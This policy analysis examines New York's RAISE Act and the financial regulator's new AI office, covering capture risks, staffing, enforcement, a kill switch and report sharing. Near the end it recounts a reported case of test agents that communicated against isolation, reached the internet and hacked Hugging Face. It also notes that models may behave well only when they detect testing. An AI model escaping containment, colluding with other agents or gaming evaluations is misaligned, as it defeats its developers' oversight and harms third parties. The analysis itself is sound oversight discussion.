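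This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, the most important of the ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, have no counterpart in banking. Second, the office lacks examination powers. DFS learned to judge internal controls by sending examiners to compare a firm's policies with its records. The office will see AI developers' policies but has no clear right to their records, so it can't use much of the experience that is supposed to qualify it. The Act would suit DFS better if it let the department examine developers.

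### Capture

Several features of the arrangement give reason to ask whether the department could come to serve the firms it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The law firms that analysed the Act did not raise this concern.

The most obvious difference is in funding. More than 3,000 institutions share the cost of the department's other work, but only a handful of large developers will pay for the AI office, so each has a strong reason to watch the office's budget and complain about it. The Act requires them to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what, so they will also have reason to lobby over the formula.

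Even so, the fees seem less dangerous than they look. DFS sets them, and a developer that doesn't pay can't legally operate a frontier model in New York. Unlike banks, AI developers also can't choose another regulator. A bank can hold a federal charter instead of a state one, so DFS has a reason to please the banks that pay its fees, and one of its statutory goals is to make the state charter more attractive. A developer could avoid DFS only by keeping its frontier models out of New York, which would mean giving up its customers there.

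Fees also give the office some independence, because it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax revenue. But this protection is limited, since financial firms were already paying for DFS when Harris told legislators in February 2025 that it was under-resourced.

Hiring is a more serious concern. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the office may have to recruit from those companies, and its staff may hope to return. That could make them reluctant to antagonize developers. Bank examiners face the same temptation, but they have hundreds of possible employers, while two or three developers may account for most of an AI specialist's job prospects. The Act adds no waiting period before an official can join a developer and leaves the matter to the state's general ethics rules.

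DFS must also promote business. The New York State Senate's *Declaration of policy* directs the superintendent to "foster the growth of the financial industry" and to encourage economic development through regulation and supervision. Only the second duty covers AI companies, but the new office also has "innovation" in its name. A superintendent who wants developers to invest in New York may hesitate to write demanding rules for them.

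The best evidence against capture is the department's record of fining large banks. It fined Deutsche Bank $425 million, so it is evidently willing to upset rich companies, and Borgia called it "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". But it imposed that fine under banking law, with access to the bank's records, and it can fine an AI developer only $1,000 a day. The attorney general, who can sue without the superintendent's permission, is a better safeguard here, at least when the evidence is public.

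Secrecy is the bigger worry, because it would make capture hard to notice. The state's freedom of information law doesn't cover the incident reports, and the annual report will be anonymised. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider negotiating a schedule with less frequent risk summaries. If the office agreed to one summary a year instead of four, the Act wouldn't require it to tell anyone. The Act also has no whistleblower protections, as Agarwal pointed out, although Bores told MultiState that New York's labour law already covers most of the same conduct. DFS could reduce suspicion of capture with little effort by publishing every schedule it agrees to.

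## Setting up the office in 2026 and the question of technical capacity

To prepare for the Act, Hochul brought together DFS, the state's Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). So the Division, which lost its guaranteed role in the Act, is still helping to set up the new system.

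### Letters to banks about frontier models

On 21 May DFS sent two letters on cyberattacks to the firms it already regulated. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a few weeks earlier, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the banking industry because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws.

In the first letter, DFS warned that frontier models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding and exploiting such flaws, as quoted in Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). DFS wanted firms to prepare before these models became more widely available, and recommended that they update their risk assessments and consider replacing outdated systems. The second letter listed defences for any period of heightened threat, including testing backups, checking how quickly systems could recover and rehearsing incident response, according to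 Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). DFS left each firm to decide which measures suited it.

Neither letter added legal duties to Part 500, but both indicate what examiners will expect, as Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats Frontier AI Risks* points out. A bank that ignores the advice may have to explain why at its next examination. DFS can't examine an AI developer, so similar advice to a developer would carry much less weight.

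In September DFS returned to the subject, citing the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a market development that can require a firm to update its risk assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. It also wanted firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one provider. Pape (2026) notes in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the department's earlier vendor guidance did not cover this question.

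This is good evidence that DFS can follow frontier AI and react within weeks, at least when it's giving advice rather than writing a regulation. But the expertise it used was in defending banks. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), the May letter on AI was narrower than the department's 2024 guidance and concentrated on models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. To write the letter, DFS had to understand what such a model could do to a bank, but it didn't have to measure the model's abilities itself.

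Judging a developer's safety tests is a different skill, and one that DFS's staff don't practice in their work with banks. If a developer reports that its model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, a reviewer would need to know which steps are difficult in a real laboratory, whether the test covered them, and how hard the testers tried to get past the model's refusals. In tests for loss of control, the reviewer would need to consider that the model may have behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested.

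### A deputy director and a registration portal

On 21 September Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the office that administers the Act. Marc Gilman became deputy director, responsible for putting the Act into practice. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that he had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company. The company's biography describes him as a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham Law School.

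That background suits much of the job. DIGIT itself can penalize companies only for problems with filings and fees, and a former compliance chief should know how companies interpret rules and where their internal controls tend to be weak. But nothing in the published biography suggests experience testing AI models, so the office needs other people for that.

The appointment came almost six months after Hochul signed the amendment and a little over three months before the Act takes effect. DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act. WRFA reports that more full-time staff were due to join DIGIT "in the coming weeks and months". Neither Spangler's nor WRFA's account of the launch includes a director's name, headcount, budget or list of technical posts. These details would show how seriously the state takes the job, and DFS could easily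 publish them.

They would also allow a comparison with the department's virtual currency team. DIGIT may not need as many people, since it has only a handful of large developers to watch. A few experienced model testers would probably help it more than dozens of additional compliance officers.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among those that must register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register. The article mentions fines of up to $1 million, but DFS itself can impose only the much smaller daily penalty.

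Members of the public can also report suspected critical safety incidents to DIGIT, which could partly make up for developers' freedom to decide whether an incident counts. If a model broke into a company's network, for example, the company could report it even if the developer didn't. But the office will probably receive many mistaken or frivolous reports that someone will have to sort through.

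Neither EconoTimes nor Chip Dispatch mentions proposed regulations in its account of the portal. Chip Dispatch objects that enforcement powers without a published procedure leave regulators with wide discretion. DIGIT must also adopt a rule before it can require full safety frameworks or reports of near misses. If it takes as long as DFS did with its last changes to Part 500, for its first year or more it will have only the documents that the Act itself requires.

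### The attorney general's unit

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring when James announced it.

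The unit partly answers Frazier's worry that the attorney general would lack the technical staff to enforce the law. But it also has to enforce laws on companion chatbots, children's use of chatbots and AI-generated intimate images. In James (2026), *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, the attorney general lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects, but does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Consumer complaints are likely to far outnumber cases about catastrophic risk and could easily take up most of the unit's time.

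The attorney general also has a source of information that doesn't depend on DIGIT. In September her office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. An employee who knows that a developer has hidden an incident can use it to report directly to the attorney general, who can sue the developer.

### Who could judge the science

The state's most promising source of scientific expertise is outside DFS. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. The centre will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts, according to Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that it will bring together more than 80 scientists,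 and it has $55 million in donations and capital funding. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its research will include whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results.

Chip Dispatch reports that the centre will also work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. That would put scientists on the work DFS is least prepared to do. The table lists the office's main duties and the people who could carry them out.

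| Duty | Skills it needs | People known to be available |
|---|---|---|
| Checking registrations and collecting fees | Company law, accounting, billing | Gilman and DFS staff, who do similar work for financial firms |
| Judging safety frameworks | Corporate governance, cybersecurity, model testing, biology | Gilman and DFS staff for governance and security; the Binghamton centre for the science |
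| Investigating incidents | Computer forensics, analysis of model behaviour, knowledge of biological threats | DFS cybersecurity staff, with possible help from the centre and the homeland security division |
| Studying a "kill switch" | Knowledge of how developers run and shut down models | No named specialist; possibly the centre |

DFS looks ready for the first duty. The hardest part may be dealing with a company that denies having a frontier model. To check that claim, DIGIT would have to estimate whether training passed the Act's computing threshold, which means knowing roughly how many chips the company used, how fast they were and how long they ran.

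The centre's help with frameworks has limits. SUNY, the state university system, described it in January as an academic hub for foundational research, and academics usually work more slowly than a regulator needs. In the months after that announcement, the university still had to look for staff and temporary premises, according to its student newspaper, Pipe Dream. Some of the 80 scientists may be professors who already have other jobs. The Act also does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so it can test models that are available to the public but would need a developer's consent to test internal ones.

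Investigating an incident could be harder still. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

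If an incident like this hurt no one, DIGIT might have to decide under the Act whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used a route the company had left open. That would be difficult, because the office would have to obtain long records of what the agents did, read them, and understand how such models behave. A bank's intrusion specialist could trace how the agents got in, but might not be able to tell whether they had concealed anything from their developer.

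### The kill switch

When Hochul introduced Gilman, she also said the state could look into an AI "kill switch". This would let a developer or the government turn off a model in an emergency (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). Governor Gavin Newsom of California has made similar proposals. A bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems.

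A developer can probably cut off access to a model on its own servers easily, but stopping copies on other companies' machines is much harder, and a developer can't recall model weights that the public has downloaded. The state would also have to decide who could order a shutdown and how to test the shutdown mechanism. DIGIT would need engineers who know how developers run their models, and none of its announced staff has that background.

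A financial regulator can help here. If several banks used the same model to detect fraud, switching it off would disrupt all of them at once. DFS told firms in September to look for this kind of shared dependence, so it may already know which banks would be in trouble, and its examiners can check that those banks have a fallback. Hochul has not given this as a reason for involving DFS, but it is a better argument for the department than most of the ones officials have offered.

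DIGIT probably couldn't impose a kill switch by regulation, because the Act doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. The office could study the idea and recommend a change in the law.

### Sharing reports with other states

In a Lawfare article on 24 September, Keshav Narayan proposed that states share confidential reports on frontier AI through a secure platform already used in financial regulation. Because the department is a financial regulator, New York would not need a new law to take part. Narayan worries that the most serious risks may appear while a model is still inside the company, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version has. DIGIT will receive summaries of the risks from this internal use, but most other states won't, even though a cyberattack or an engineered disease could easily reach them.

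The Act seems to allow this, since DIGIT may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other government authorities. DFS would also be more likely than an emergency agency or an attorney general to have access to a platform for financial regulators. That is convenient, but it isn't a decisive reason to choose DFS, because emergency agencies also have ways to share sensitive information.

The plan's biggest weakness is that the platform may not reach the right people. California's reports, for example, go to its emergency agency. In a state without a frontier AI law, a report might reach a banking department with nobody qualified to read it. State governments are already short of AI staff. In a November survey reported by StateScoop, 75% of state technology officials called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mainly manage AI within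 government, so the survey is only indirect evidence about regulators.

Confidentiality is another problem. New York's exemption from its own freedom of information law doesn't apply in other states, so each recipient would need a legal way to keep the reports secret. Every additional user would also give hackers another way in, and a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls would be valuable to them. Developers might respond by writing vaguer reports.

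New York could start by sharing the information with California and Illinois, whose own frontier AI law takes effect in 2027. Both would clearly have a use for it, though three states hardly need a nationwide platform to exchange it.

### Reactions to the office

Most of the reactions had little to do with DFS. The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed DIGIT in January, before it had any staff, as "a forward-thinking move" that would give businesses a clear and consistent framework (Tech:NYC (2026)). The group did not discuss whether a financial regulator should run the office.

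The Act's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, joined Hochul at the September news conference. Edwards was more critical, calling Hochul's interest in stronger rules an about-face from a governor who had watered down the original bill. Chip Dispatch addresses the office more directly, asking whether DIGIT will hire enough people to enforce the 72-hour reporting rule.

The White House objected to state regulation in general. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation, an argument that would also apply if New York had chosen its emergency agency. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had already announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override them. But these threats could worsen DIGIT's staffing problem, because a specialist with a well-paid job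 at a developer may hesitate to join an office that a court or Congress could soon leave with little to do.
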